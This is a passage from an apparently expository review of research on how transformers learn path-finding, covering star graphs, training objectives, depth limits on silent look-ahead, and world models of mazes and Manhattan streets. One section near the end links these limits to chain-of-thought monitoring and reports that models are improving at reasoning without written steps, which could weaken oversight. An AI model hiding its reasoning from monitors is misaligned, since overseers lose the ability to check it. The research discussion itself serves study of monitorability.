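with the prompt left out for brevity. The two products are equal, but the second is much easier to learn on a star, because each factor takes at most one look-up. Next-token training uses only the first. Their alternative, MLM-U, hides a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, and trains the model to fill them in from the rest. This covers every order, including the one from the goal back to the center.

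On stars with two arms, next-token training reached 50 percent accuracy and MLM-U reached 100 percent. Adding a reversed copy of every training sequence to next-token training gave 49 percent. So learning to write the path backward didn't teach the model to choose the right first node when writing forward.

Part of MLM-U's advantage may come from dropping the causal mask, which Kitouni and colleagues kept for next-token training. They report consistent results when they used the same network for all methods, but the mask still differed. Frydenlund's experiments suggest that the mask matters on this task.

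### From stars to mazes

Several of the same researchers then applied MLM-U to mazes. In *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024) trained models with 8 million parameters on 100,000 loop-free mazes of each size and tested them on 2,000 new ones. The table shows the percentage of test mazes for which the complete route was right.

| Training | 5×5 | 10×10 | 15×15 | 20×20 | 30×30 |
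|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100 | 45.2 | 24.4 | 20.6 | 18.8 |
| MLM-U | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93.8 |

MLM-U also needed a quarter as many training mazes. On 20×20 mazes, increasing the model from 3 million to 8 million parameters raised its accuracy from 85 to 100 percent.

A second kind of maze had walls in 30 to 50 percent of its cells and often several possible routes. On 30×30 mazes of this kind, the 8-million-parameter model trained with MLM-U reached 85.5 percent, compared with a published result of 70.2 percent for a 175-million-parameter next-token model. The next-token model had also learned from records of the A* search algorithm solving each maze, while the MLM-U model had no such records.

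These large differences show that the problem with next-token training isn't confined to star graphs. But the networks again differed between the two training methods. Nolte and colleagues gave next-token training the network design that suited it better, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective.

The maze models also probably didn't fail in exactly the way the star models did. A maze has forks all along the route, and choosing correctly near the goal may require looking only a few steps ahead, so teacher forcing does provide easier versions of the problem. A long route through a 30×30 maze passes so many forks that a model guessing at each would almost never complete it. The next-token model completed 18.8 percent of its routes, so it had probably learned to do more than follow corridors, although some of its successes may be short routes.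 Whether MLM-U led to internal search remains open, and because the test mazes were the same size as the training mazes, the results don't show how the models would perform on other sizes.

### The star graph as a test for new objectives

Since 2025, researchers have regularly used star graphs to test new ways of training language models. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), the model learns to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear, an idea close to Frydenlund's ranking. The paper reports that only this model reached perfect test accuracy after training on 300,000 stars with five arms and paths of length five. Models with four separate outputs for the next four tokens failed, so having to predict several tokens ahead isn't always enough.

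*Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) inserts extra tokens into the training sequences and has the model predict later tokens from them. This let GPT-2 Large solve star graphs of several sizes. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains the model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token, and reports strong results from only 200,000 examples. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) keeps next-token training but changes the data, copying a random later stretch of the path into the training answer as a subgoal.

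Diffusion language models start from a fully hidden answer and fill it in over several rounds, in no fixed order. On star graphs with five arms and paths of length five, *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) found that these models reached nearly perfect accuracy, while next-token training reached only 20 percent, which is chance. However, training the diffusion models was very unstable across eight runs with different random seeds. Their accuracy also fell back to chance when they had to predict the first token of a block from only the text they had already finalized.

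Frydenlund argues that the star task isn't suitable for judging new methods, because small changes to the data can make it learnable with ordinary training. This is a fair warning about claims that a training objective improves planning in general. The original researchers conjectured more broadly that a model trained on novels would learn to write a resolution from the backstory already on the page, but would never learn to plan the backstory in advance. They didn't test this, and their only evidence outside path-finding is that a small transformer learned three-digit addition from fewer examples with teacherless training than with ordinary training. Frydenlund expects the problem mainly where a model has to reassemble a graph from shuffled edges.

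A transformer with a causal mask learned to find paths on small star graphs through ordinary next-token training when its examples included easier versions of the problem. Without those examples, the same architecture scored at chance. A model can therefore learn a shortcut even when its layers could carry out the whole search, because its training signal never rewards the first steps of that search.

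## How many steps ahead can a model learn to look in a single pass?

GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, yet Bachmann and Nagarajan could not train it to choose between two arms when the goal was only four edges from the center. A network may fail because it has too few layers for the computation, because training never finds the right weights even though it has enough layers, or because it learns a method on short paths that breaks down on longer ones. Researchers have measured these limits separately and found that they differ widely.

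### What the layers can compute

Path merging can double a model's reach with each layer, so the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the path length. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) generalizes this by comparing a transformer to a group of computers that work in parallel. Each computer holds a small part of the input. In every round, each one processes what is in its memory, and then they all exchange messages at once. A token position corresponds roughly to a computer, and an attention layer to a round of messages.

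The comparison works in both directions. A transformer with R+1 layers can imitate R rounds, and the computers can imitate L layers in a number of rounds proportional to L. Algorithms for such computers can already sort a graph into its connected parts in few rounds. If no two connected nodes are more than D edges apart, a transformer can therefore do it with

$$L = O(\log D)$$

layers, which means that doubling D adds only a fixed number of layers.

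Whether a transformer needs that many layers depends on an unproved assumption, the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture. It concerns the task of distinguishing, for example, one ring of 1,000 nodes from two 500-node rings. Every node has two neighbors in both cases, so a computer that has traced only a short stretch of ring can't distinguish them. If each computer doubles the stretch it has traced in every round, about ten rounds are enough. The conjecture is that no method does fundamentally better as the rings grow, provided that each computer's memory stays much smaller than the graph. If so, the number of layers must also grow at least in proportion to log D.

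Recent work hasn't changed the status of the conjecture. *Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025) explains that a proof would be difficult because even showing that the number of rounds must grow at all, for a problem that ordinary computers solve efficiently, would settle a major open question about which such problems very shallow circuits can solve. *On Solving Problems of Substantially Super-linear Complexity in $N^{o(1)}$ Rounds* (2026) notes that nobody has a logarithmic lower bound for any natural problem in this setting. *Improved Massively Parallel Shortest Path Computation* (October 2026) still treats the conjecture as a barrier, but adds that geometric information can get around it. This is similar to the star graphs that Noroozizadeh and colleagues stored as a geometry.

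The lower bound also applies only to narrow networks. In Sanford and colleagues' version, the vector length times the number of heads must grow more slowly than D. A position with a vector as long as the prompt could collect the entire graph, and its feed-forward part, which the theory assumes can compute anything, could then find the answer. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) shows that logarithmic depth is unnecessary when width is proportional to the size of the graph. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) notes that the bound can also be avoided by giving the network an astronomically large number of blank tokens to work with.

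So the bound has little relevance to the star graphs in most experiments. A star with two arms of six edges has 13 nodes, and even a very small transformer has vectors of 128 numbers.

The positive result doesn't translate directly into small models either, because the notation hides constants. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) gives explicit numbers for one construction. It needs d layers for graphs of up to

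$$2^{(d-20)/2}$$

nodes, so 32 layers are enough for 64 nodes, while 20 layers are enough for only one. The construction also uses an input whose length grows with the cube of the number of nodes. It shows what weights could do in principle, and a trained network may well need fewer layers.

Sanford and colleagues did find the predicted relationship in trained models, on a simpler task that repeats the look-up of an induction head k times. In the string `baebcabebdea`, the last letter is a, and the most recent earlier a is followed by b. That is one hop. The most recent b before that one is followed by c, so two hops lead to c. They prove that

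$$\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers are enough for k hops. They then trained models with two to six layers on a mixture of problems with 0 to 16 hops. Four layers handled up to 4 hops, five layers up to 8 and six layers all 16, just as the formula predicts. The attention patterns also resembled the intermediate results in the proof.

Here the models learned to look about as many steps ahead as the theory allows, but on star graphs with a single depth they fall far short of that limit.

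### Training on one depth at a time

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained models on star-shaped graphs with k arms of m edges each. The start is the center and the goal is the end of one arm. The model has to output only the first node after the center on the path to the goal. The depth m is how far it has to look ahead, so a model that works backward from the goal has to trace m−1 steps to reach that node. They shuffled the edges and the node numbers, and kept every test graph out of the training set.

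Each training run used one depth and one number of arms, so the model never trained on an easier version of its problem. It was also never given the later nodes of the path, which rules out the Clever Hans shortcut. Its only training signal was whether its single answer was right.

Guessing among the center's neighbors is right half the time with two arms but only a tenth of the time with ten. To compare them, Xu and colleagues use a skill score,

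$$\text{Skill} = \frac{\text{Acc} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. An accuracy of 70 percent gives a skill of 0.4 with two arms and 0.67 with ten. The score is negative for a model that does worse than guessing, for instance because it names nodes that aren't neighbors of the center at all.

A depth counts as reached if the model beats guessing for at least one of five arm counts (2, 3, 4, 5 and 10). The threshold for beating guessing is strict, since a guessing model would pass at most once in 100,000 tests of a given arm count. The criterion is otherwise lenient, because the model has to pass for only one arm count and its accuracy there can be far from perfect.

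The table shows the number of arm counts, out of five, at which each trained model beat guessing. A dash means there was no such run.

| Model | Training examples per run | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, trained from scratch | 100,000 | 4 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 5 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 5 | 4 | 0 | – |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 0 | – |
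| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The small transformer has eight layers with one attention head each. The Qwen models are open language models from Alibaba with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4o is an OpenAI model from 2024. These models had trained on large amounts of text before Xu and colleagues fine-tuned them on stars.

A model thousands of times larger than the small transformer learned to look at most two steps further ahead. Accuracy was almost always either near perfect or close to guessing.

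The small transformer still learned depth 3 and failed at depth 4 when given 16 or 32 layers, more heads, or longer vectors. Some of these changes made it worse. With eight heads, for example, it no longer learned depth 3 with five arms. Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model climbs about one edge per layer, so 32 layers should be more than enough for a star with nine nodes, even without merging.

The ceiling is less certain for the larger models. Qwen 3-32B learned depth 5 with four and five arms but not with two, three or ten, and GPT-4o learned it with every arm count except four. There is no obvious reason why four arms should be harder than both three and five, so the gaps look like bad luck in individual runs. That would fit the large differences between random seeds that Frydenlund found on star graphs. If luck is the cause, repeating the runs at depth 6 might produce an occasional success.

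The effect of more training data is also an open question, especially since GPT-4o was trained on only 100 examples, repeated ten times. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) argues that models can learn to chain several look-ups internally, but only with a great deal of training data. Xu and colleagues can't rule out that more data would help, but they doubt it would be enough, because accuracy falls from perfect to chance within one step of depth. Frydenlund's experiments support them for small models, since 100 million fresh examples weren't enough for an eight-layer model to learn depth 4 through ordinary training on whole paths.

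### First any neighbor, then the whole method

The small transformer's learning curves have two stages. In the first, accuracy rises to 1/k, the level a model reaches by naming any neighbor of the start. With ten arms, the model didn't reach even 1/k, so that failure comes from trouble reading a long list of edges and isn't evidence about its ability to look ahead.

In the second stage of a successful run, accuracy quickly jumps from the level of guessing to almost perfect. In a failed run, the training loss keeps falling while the loss on held-out graphs starts to rise. The model is memorizing the answer to each training graph, which doesn't help on new graphs because the node numbers are random. The fine-tuned language models went through the same two stages, except that they always completed the first.

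The abrupt jump fits Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument that going only part of the way back from the goal earns the model nothing.

What the successful models learned seems to be backward chaining, though the evidence is thinner than for the tree model. Xu and colleagues looked at where the last token of the prompt directs its attention and measured how much of the attention to edges goes to the goal's arm:

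$$\text{BR} = \frac{\text{attention to edges on the goal's arm}}{\text{attention to all edges}}$$

If attention were spread evenly across k arms, the goal's arm would receive 1/k of it. In the small transformer at depth 3, attention became more concentrated on the goal's arm as the number of arms grew. With four and five arms, the early layers attended to the goal and later layers attended to edges progressively closer to the start. Failed models did not show this pattern.

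With two arms the ratio was 0.50, exactly what evenly spread attention would give, but the model still solved the task perfectly. The researchers point out that there are other ways to solve the two-arm task. For example, a model could follow one arm outward and, if the goal isn't at the end, choose the other. The computation may also happen at other positions in the prompt, as it does at the register tokens in the tree model, and this measure would miss it. Nobody has patched activations in these models to see whether the attended edges decide the answer.

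### Going deeper than the training graphs

Xu and colleagues then tested the version of each language model trained on the hardest stars it could learn, using stars of depth 3 to 10. Skill was nearly perfect on stars no deeper than the training graphs. Every model except Qwen 2.5-7B also beat guessing on stars at least one step deeper.

Qwen 3-32B, trained at depth 5, stayed above chance up to depth 8. The paper reports four extra steps for GPT-4o, also trained at depth 5. That would be depth 9, but the abstract gives eight as the maximum. At these depths, accuracy averaged over the arm counts was better than guessing, which does not establish reliable path-finding.

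GPT-4o does better than chance on stars of depth 6 when it is trained on stars of depth 5, but not when it is trained on stars of depth 6. The network can evidently carry out a six-step computation at least some of the time, but it doesn't learn to do so from examples of that depth alone.

Many of the wrong answers were nodes on the correct arm but too far from the center. In the arm 9–2–7–3–8, with 9 as the center and 8 as the goal, the right answer is 2, but a model that had learned at depth 3 to go back exactly two nodes from the goal would answer 7. Such a model would score below guessing, since 7 can never be right, and several models did score well below guessing on deep stars. For Qwen 2.5-7B, 95 percent of errors were nodes too far out on the correct arm. Models that had never got past naming neighbors did not make this error.

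Qwen 2.5-7B probably learned a fixed number of look-ups, and the models that go deeper must have something more flexible. Xu and colleagues found that more capable models make fewer errors on the correct arm, and suspect that these models learn several strategies at once. The models may instead just be better at recognizing when they have reached a neighbor of the start, and we can't tell from the errors alone which explanation is right.

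A separate experiment with the small transformer shows that its own ceiling of three steps isn't due to a lack of layers. The researchers first trained it to write the nodes from the goal back to the answer. They then removed the written nodes one by one, starting at the goal, until the model had to give the answer directly. Trained this way, the same eight-layer network reached depth 6 on stars with two arms, but got every answer wrong at depth 7. With three or more arms it still didn't get past depth 3, so this training helps only on simple graphs, and the network may have learned one of the methods that work only for two arms.

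The language models had no trouble looking up one node at a time. When Xu and colleagues let them keep writing out the nodes, the models learned stars of depth 20 within about 20 training updates.

### Total failure and deep success

Two earlier results had seemed hard to reconcile. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models scored at chance on every star graph tested, even when trained to predict only the first node. But the six-layer model in Saparov and colleagues' *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* looked 20 steps ahead almost without error.

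Bachmann and Nagarajan reported a complete failure rather than a depth limit, perhaps partly because they never tested a shallow enough star. Their smallest star had arms of four edges, one more than the small transformer in *The Depth Ceiling* can learn.

The training mix explains the rest. Saparov and colleagues trained their model on every look-ahead from 1 to 20, so it could build up its method from the easy cases, as Frydenlund suggested. A model that sees only depth 6 has to find all the look-ups at once. Xu and colleagues likewise say that the mixed training data guides the model to the strategy, while their own experiment tests whether models find it unaided.

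Frydenlund's runs come closest to a direct test because they change the training mix but not the model's design. Varying the path lengths was enough to make the smallest star graphs learnable. Sanford and colleagues' hop task is also consistent with this. Their models were trained on every number of hops from 0 to 16 and gave an answer at each position of the string, so they got far more feedback per example than a model that outputs a single node.

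The mix is not a complete solution, since most of Saparov and colleagues' runs still failed on larger graphs. But how far a given network can learn to look ahead depends on which other problems it is trained on, so the same eight-layer model may look three steps ahead or many more.

### Models that nobody trained on stars

Xu and colleagues couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, so they only prompted it. They asked for the answer alone, either with no examples or with three solved stars of the same shape that showed answers but no steps. The table gives the skill averaged over the five arm counts.

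| Model | Examples in the prompt | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | three | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | none | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | three | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Given three examples, GPT-5.4 still beat guessing at depth 7 but not at depth 8. This is the paper's highest figure for a model that hadn't been trained on the task, but it isn't quite comparable with the others. It doesn't show what GPT-5.4 would discover if trained on star graphs, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what similar puzzles were in its training data.

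The paper puts GPT-4o's limit without examples at depth 4 and GPT-5.4's at depth 5, and takes this as a sign that scaling alone does little. But its table suggests a larger gain between the two models, with skill rising from 0.22 to 0.86 at depth 4 and from zero to 0.46 at depth 5.

The limit of 5 for GPT-5.4 is also partly due to the threshold. The researchers tested it on only 100 graphs per setting, so it had to beat guessing by a large margin to pass. At depth 6 with ten arms, it got 25 right and needed 26. Across all five arm counts at that depth, its scores work out to about 207 correct out of 500, compared with about 138 for guessing. A gap that large is very unlikely to be luck, so GPT-5.4 was probably looking six steps ahead some of the time, even without examples.

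Xu and colleagues connect their results to monitoring an AI system through its written reasoning. If a model can't plan many steps silently, it has to write its plan down, where people or other programs can read it.

They expect the limit to hold in the strongest current models too, but later results on other tasks make that doubtful. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how hard a math problem models can solve without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong students about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. The institute's own summary, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

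Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reasoning without written steps improves as models get better at predicting text, and with some changes of architecture. That is at odds with the idea that scale barely matters. But the time a student needs to solve a problem doesn't measure how many steps ahead a model must look. A problem that takes a student 40 minutes may need a lot of knowledge or parallel calculation but only a short chain of dependent steps, so a model could improve greatly on such problems and still fail on a star of depth 8.

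## Does the training data decide whether a model learns a map?

The mix of training problems strongly affects how far ahead a model learns to look, and may also affect whether it forms a map. Some models learn from efficient routes between a start and a goal, while others learn from random walks, in which each step goes to a randomly chosen neighbor. Two studies compared models trained on each kind of data and reported better maps after random walks, although the models also differed in other ways.

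### Wandering and solving on a 4×4 grid

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained three models with the design of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. The prompts describe walks on a 4×4 grid without walls, alternating node names and compass directions:

`ab EAST cd SOUTH ef NORTH cd`

The 16 nodes get new random names in every sequence. The model can store the shape of the grid in its weights, but it has to work out from the prompt which name belongs where.

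One model, the foraging model, learned to continue random walks of 120 steps. Another, the Hamiltonian model, read a Hamiltonian path, which visits all 16 nodes exactly once, and then had to write a shortest path between a given start and goal. The third was the Hamiltonian model trained further on the same task, but with random walks of 10 to 50 steps in the prompt. These walks included every node on any shortest path.

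On unfamiliar 5×5 grids, the foraging model predicted the next step correctly 98.3 percent of the time. The Hamiltonian model was perfect under its training conditions, but it solved only 3.6 percent of paths from one edge of a 5×5 grid to the opposite edge. Such a path can require four steps in the same direction, and the training grid has room for only three. It also scored zero when the walks in the prompt were any length other than the training length.

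The fine-tuned model did better. It scored above 97 percent on every walk length it had trained on, 42.2 percent on 5×5 grids and 17.4 percent on 6×6 grids. On edge-to-edge paths it scored 78 percent, but only 28.6 percent on paths longer than the six-step maximum of a 4×4 grid.

The 98.3 and 3.6 percent figures are not directly comparable. The foraging model never had to reach a goal, and usually several next steps were correct. It could have avoided every illegal move by always stepping back to the previous node. The Hamiltonian model had to get a whole path right. If its errors were independent, 3.6 percent on a four-step path would mean about 44 percent accuracy per step, which is still poor. Better evidence that the foraging model learned a map is that it always named the correct next node when the prompt gave the direction, which stepping back can't explain.

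### Reversing the last move

The foraging model does step back at first. Baumgartner and colleagues measured this preference by comparing the logit z of the reverse direction with the average logit of the other legal moves:

$$B = z(d_{\text{rev}}) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{d' \neq d_{\text{rev}}} z(d')$$

where n is the number of legal moves. After two or three steps, B was 0.114, which makes reversing about 12 percent more likely than a typical alternative, and the model's accuracy was 100 percent. At around 11 steps, B had fallen to 0.029 and accuracy to 71 percent. Beyond 30 steps, B was close to zero and accuracy was back above 96 percent.

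The researchers interpret the dip as a transition from a simple rule to a map. Part of the rule's mechanism is visible in layer 1, where several attention heads at a direction token attend to the node before the current one, where a reversal would lead.

The early preference for reversing isn't necessarily a shortcut, though. After two steps, there is no way to tell where the grid ends, so reversing is the only move certain to be legal. A perfect predictor would also favor reversing, but only until the walk had revealed other legal moves, so its accuracy would never dip. The foraging model seems to stop favoring reversing before the walk has provided enough information to predict other legal moves.

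### Erasing the directions

Linear probes predicted a node's coordinates from the foraging model's activations more accurately in deeper layers. The R² score, which is 1 for perfect predictions, rose from 0.15 at layer 1 to about 0.93 at layer 8. In the last two layers, nodes with the same available moves had similar activations, so the four central nodes formed a single group.

To find out when the model no longer needs the list of moves, Baumgartner and colleagues used loops such as this one:

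`aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST`

The next node is `aa`, because the four moves lead back to the start. The researchers set the vectors of all direction tokens except the last to zero at the input to a chosen layer. For loops of 4 to 12 steps, the model almost always failed when they did this in early layers, but was always right at layer 8 or later. By then, the positions that were not zeroed held all the information about the moves that the model needed. For a single step out and back, accuracy was 65 percent when the vectors were zeroed at layer 1 and 100 percent at layer 2, as the reversal rule predicts.

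In the two models trained on shortest paths, accuracy recovered gradually, with no such jump, as the erasure moved to later layers. These models depended on the direction tokens through all 12 layers. The researchers conclude that the models keep recomputing positions from the moves instead of using a map.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Setting a token's vector to zero removes everything the model has stored there, not just the direction. The maze solvers described earlier gather information about each connection at the semicolon that follows it. If the shortest-path models similarly store their map at the direction tokens, zeroing those tokens would destroy the map. The tasks also differed, since the foraging model only had to close a loop while the others had to write a path.

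Another irregularity is that nodes that mirror each other across the middle of the grid have nearly identical vectors in a plot of the Hamiltonian model's main directions of variation. The model could be exploiting symmetry in the training walks to compress its representation. But it solves its training task perfectly, so it must distinguish these nodes somewhere the plot doesn't show. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not trace the shortest-path models' failures to a mechanism.

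### Three ways to learn Manhattan

The taxi models in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) allow a closer comparison because they all learned by next-token prediction on the same kind of sequence. The sequences describe routes through a Manhattan street network with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 directed streets. A prompt gives an origin and a destination, and the model outputs compass directions one at a time. These directions don't name the intersections along the way, so the model has to keep track of its location.

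For the first dataset, the researchers took the origins and destinations of real taxi rides and computed the shortest path between each pair. For the second, they added random delays to the streets in 50 different ways and recomputed the shortest paths. The third consisted of random walks of up to about 100 moves, with each walk's endpoint listed as its destination.

All three models produced legal routes for 96 to 99 percent of new origin-destination pairs. The model trained on shortest paths found the shortest path 97 percent of the time.

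Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect 4 to show that legal moves can be weak evidence that a model has learned the state of the board. Players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. With 1,000 rows, hardly any column is ever full, so a model that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

Their own tests use longer continuations. The compression test compares two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. A model with a consistent map should allow the same continuations after both. The researchers sample 30 continuations after one route, and the pair passes only if every token in them has a probability above 1 percent after the other route.

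The distinction test measures how well a model identifies continuations that are legal in one situation but not in another. Recall is the share of these differences that the model's probabilities reflect, and precision is the share of differences implied by the model's probabilities that are real. The table gives the results in percent, along with the accuracy of a linear probe for the current intersection.

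| Training routes | Location probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91 | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 92 | 5 | 37 | 24 |
| Random walks | 99 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

The random-walk model scores by far the highest, although it fails the compression test half the time. The scores depend heavily on the 1 percent threshold. Lowering it to one in a million raises the random-walk model's compression score to 99 percent but reduces its distinction recall to 11 percent.

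Distinction recall is also a harsh test for a model trained on shortest paths. It counts every legal continuation, including long detours, to which such a model should assign very low probability, so part of the model's low score comes from having learned its task well. The compression test is fairer in this respect because the model generates the continuations.

### A street map with flyovers

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from each model's routes. They sampled 6,400 routes and traced them through the real intersections, using real streets wherever possible. When a route made an illegal move, their algorithm added a false street to a nearby intersection, choosing the street that let the rest of the route continue longest. False streets could span at most half a mile, and no intersection could have more than four outgoing streets.

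Even the random-walk model's map contained streets labeled northwest that ran east, and others that would have to pass over other streets. Under these limits, the algorithm couldn't fit 1,987 of the model's routes. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's map was incoherent, rather than correct with occasional errors.

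The comparison assumes that slips are isolated. But a model with a good map might lose track of its location and continue with directions for the wrong intersection, producing a series of related errors that the random corruption doesn't imitate.

### Forced detours

In another test, Vafa and colleagues used a fixed probability at each step to replace the model's chosen move with a random legal one that kept the destination reachable. The table shows the percentage of routes that remained valid.

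| Training routes | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

When the replacement was always the legal move to which the model gave the lowest probability, the random-walk model still produced valid routes 93 percent of the time at a detour rate of 50 percent, and 51 percent of the time at 75 percent. The other two models did about as badly as before.

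The drop from 99 to 69 percent means the model must have failed on nearly every route with a detour. The shortest-path routes average about 38 moves, so at a detour rate of 1 percent per move, only about a third of them contain a detour, and almost a third of the routes failed.

The streets stayed open in this test, and the random-walk model was almost unaffected until more than half its moves were detours. MIT's news article about the study, *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), incorrectly says that the test closed 1 percent of the streets and that detours made all the models fail. It also suggests that the random-walk model may have done better because random data contains a wider variety of next steps.

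A related reason is that detours are common in random walks but absent from the shortest-path model's training data, so one forced move away from the destination gives that model a kind of history it was not trained on. The test therefore measures familiarity with such histories as well as the quality of the map. Still, a model that could locate itself on a map and choose a route from there should recover from one wrong turn.

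Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in two existing models of the board game Othello. With 10 percent of moves replaced at random, a model trained on synthetic games still completed 97 percent of games legally, while one trained on championship games completed 5 percent.

### What the taxi models contain

*World Modeling in Transformers* examines the activations of the same three taxi models. It confirms the advantage of training on random walks but overturns the conclusion that the random-walk model's map is incoherent.

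| Training routes | Intersections readable | Location edits work | Streets readable | Compass error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 25.8° |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 23.2° |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 18.1° |

An intersection counts as readable if the researchers could identify it from the activations at least 90 percent of the time. For the edits, they changed the location stored in the activations to another intersection next to the destination. An edit worked if the model then chose the right move from the new location, and the table gives the share of intersections where edits worked more than half the time. The streets column shows how often a probe could predict the next intersection from the current activations and a move.

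All three models also contain a representation of the direction to the destination, which the researchers call a goal compass. When the researchers set it to a chosen direction, the models headed roughly that way, with the errors shown in the last column. So the models trained on solved routes do represent the direction to the destination, but they have a much poorer map.

The shortest-path model does contain information about its location. A trained linear probe identified the current intersection 92 percent of the time on ordinary routes, compared with 54 percent for the simpler method behind the table. But editing the model's activations along the probe's directions changed the move as intended in only about a fifth of cases. A compass alone can't explain how this model finds exact shortest paths through one-way streets, and the study doesn't trace what else the model uses.

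The random-walk model's errors came mostly from losing track of the current intersection. Thousands of intersections share a small part of its activation space, so their vectors overlap. On long rides far from the destination, the signal for the true intersection weakens, and the signal for another can replace it. These situations were rare in training, where origins and destinations were typically nine moves apart. They were common in the routes used to reconstruct the map, where the median distance was 32 moves.

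Adding the correct location to the activations after every move raised the share of legal rides from 91.5 to 97.3 percent and the compression score from 52 to 69 percent. The researchers could read the correct shared intersection after both routes in all 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, even though 94 of the pairs failed the test. A low compression score therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks a map.

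### Separating the data from everything else

The comparison between shortest paths and random walks is confounded by model size and amount of data. Vafa and colleagues trained a model with 89 million parameters on shortest paths and one with 1.5 billion on random walks, which also supplied 39 times as many tokens. In a smaller random-walk model that *World Modeling in Transformers* follows through training, only 22 percent of intersections were readable after about 200 million tokens, but nearly all were by the end. The shortest-path dataset has 120 million tokens, so the shortest-path model may have trained on too little data to form a map.

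The model trained on noisy shortest paths is a better comparison for the random-walk model. Both have 1.5 billion parameters, and the noisy-path model processed more tokens, 8.4 billion compared with 4.7 billion, counting repeated passes. Yet only 17 percent of its intersections were readable, and it failed after almost any detour. Neither model size nor the amount of training can explain this, so it is the strongest evidence that the kind of route matters.

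Other changes to training can still improve a model that learns from random walks. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* describes a narrower model trained on the same walks for six passes instead of one. When random detours replaced 75 percent of its moves, it produced valid routes 85 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the original model. Training the model to also predict its next internal state raised this to 95 percent, and so did training it to predict several tokens ahead.

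The effect of the data is harder to separate from that of the task in the grid experiments. The foraging model was trained to predict every step of a 120-step walk. The shortest-path models were trained to predict only the path, which averaged four nodes, and not the walk in the prompt. Over all of training, the foraging model predicted about 240 million steps and the Hamiltonian model predicted about 48 million path nodes.

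The fine-tuned model had random walks in its prompts but still had to output shortest paths, so it comes closest to separating the effect of seeing random walks from the effect of predicting them. It generalized better than the Hamiltonian model but still depended on the direction tokens, which suggests that having to predict a random walk matters more than having one in the prompt. But the fine-tuned model started from the Hamiltonian model's weights and trained at a tenth of the learning rate, so it may just have kept its earlier method. Training new models on identical prompts, and varying only which tokens they have to predict, would settle the question for these small grids.

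A model trained only on solved routes can still learn a map. The maze solvers Stan and Terry were trained this way, and both used an internal map. Each prompt listed the passages of a new maze, so the models couldn't rely on patterns learned from one fixed street network. The choice of solved problems also matters. Kim and He found that transformers trained on balanced graphs learned a search algorithm that those trained on randomly generated graphs didn't.

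Random data is not always better, either. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained chess models and tested them against an opponent that chose legal moves to provoke an illegal reply. The opponent succeeded in 97 percent of games against a model trained on 10 million random games, but in only about 39 percent against one trained on 16 million human games. When games started with 60 random moves, the opponent's success rate against the model trained on human games rose to 86 percent. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that this model had seemed reliable because its moves tended to bring play back to familiar positions.

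A model with a better map doesn't necessarily produce better routes either. The random-walk taxi model reached 81 percent of the distant destinations in one test, but it wandered on the way, as its training routes did. The researchers found a single direction in its activations that could shift it between wandering and heading almost straight for the destination. So a map of legal moves and a bearing toward the destination may be enough for fairly direct routes, without any internal search along the streets ahead.

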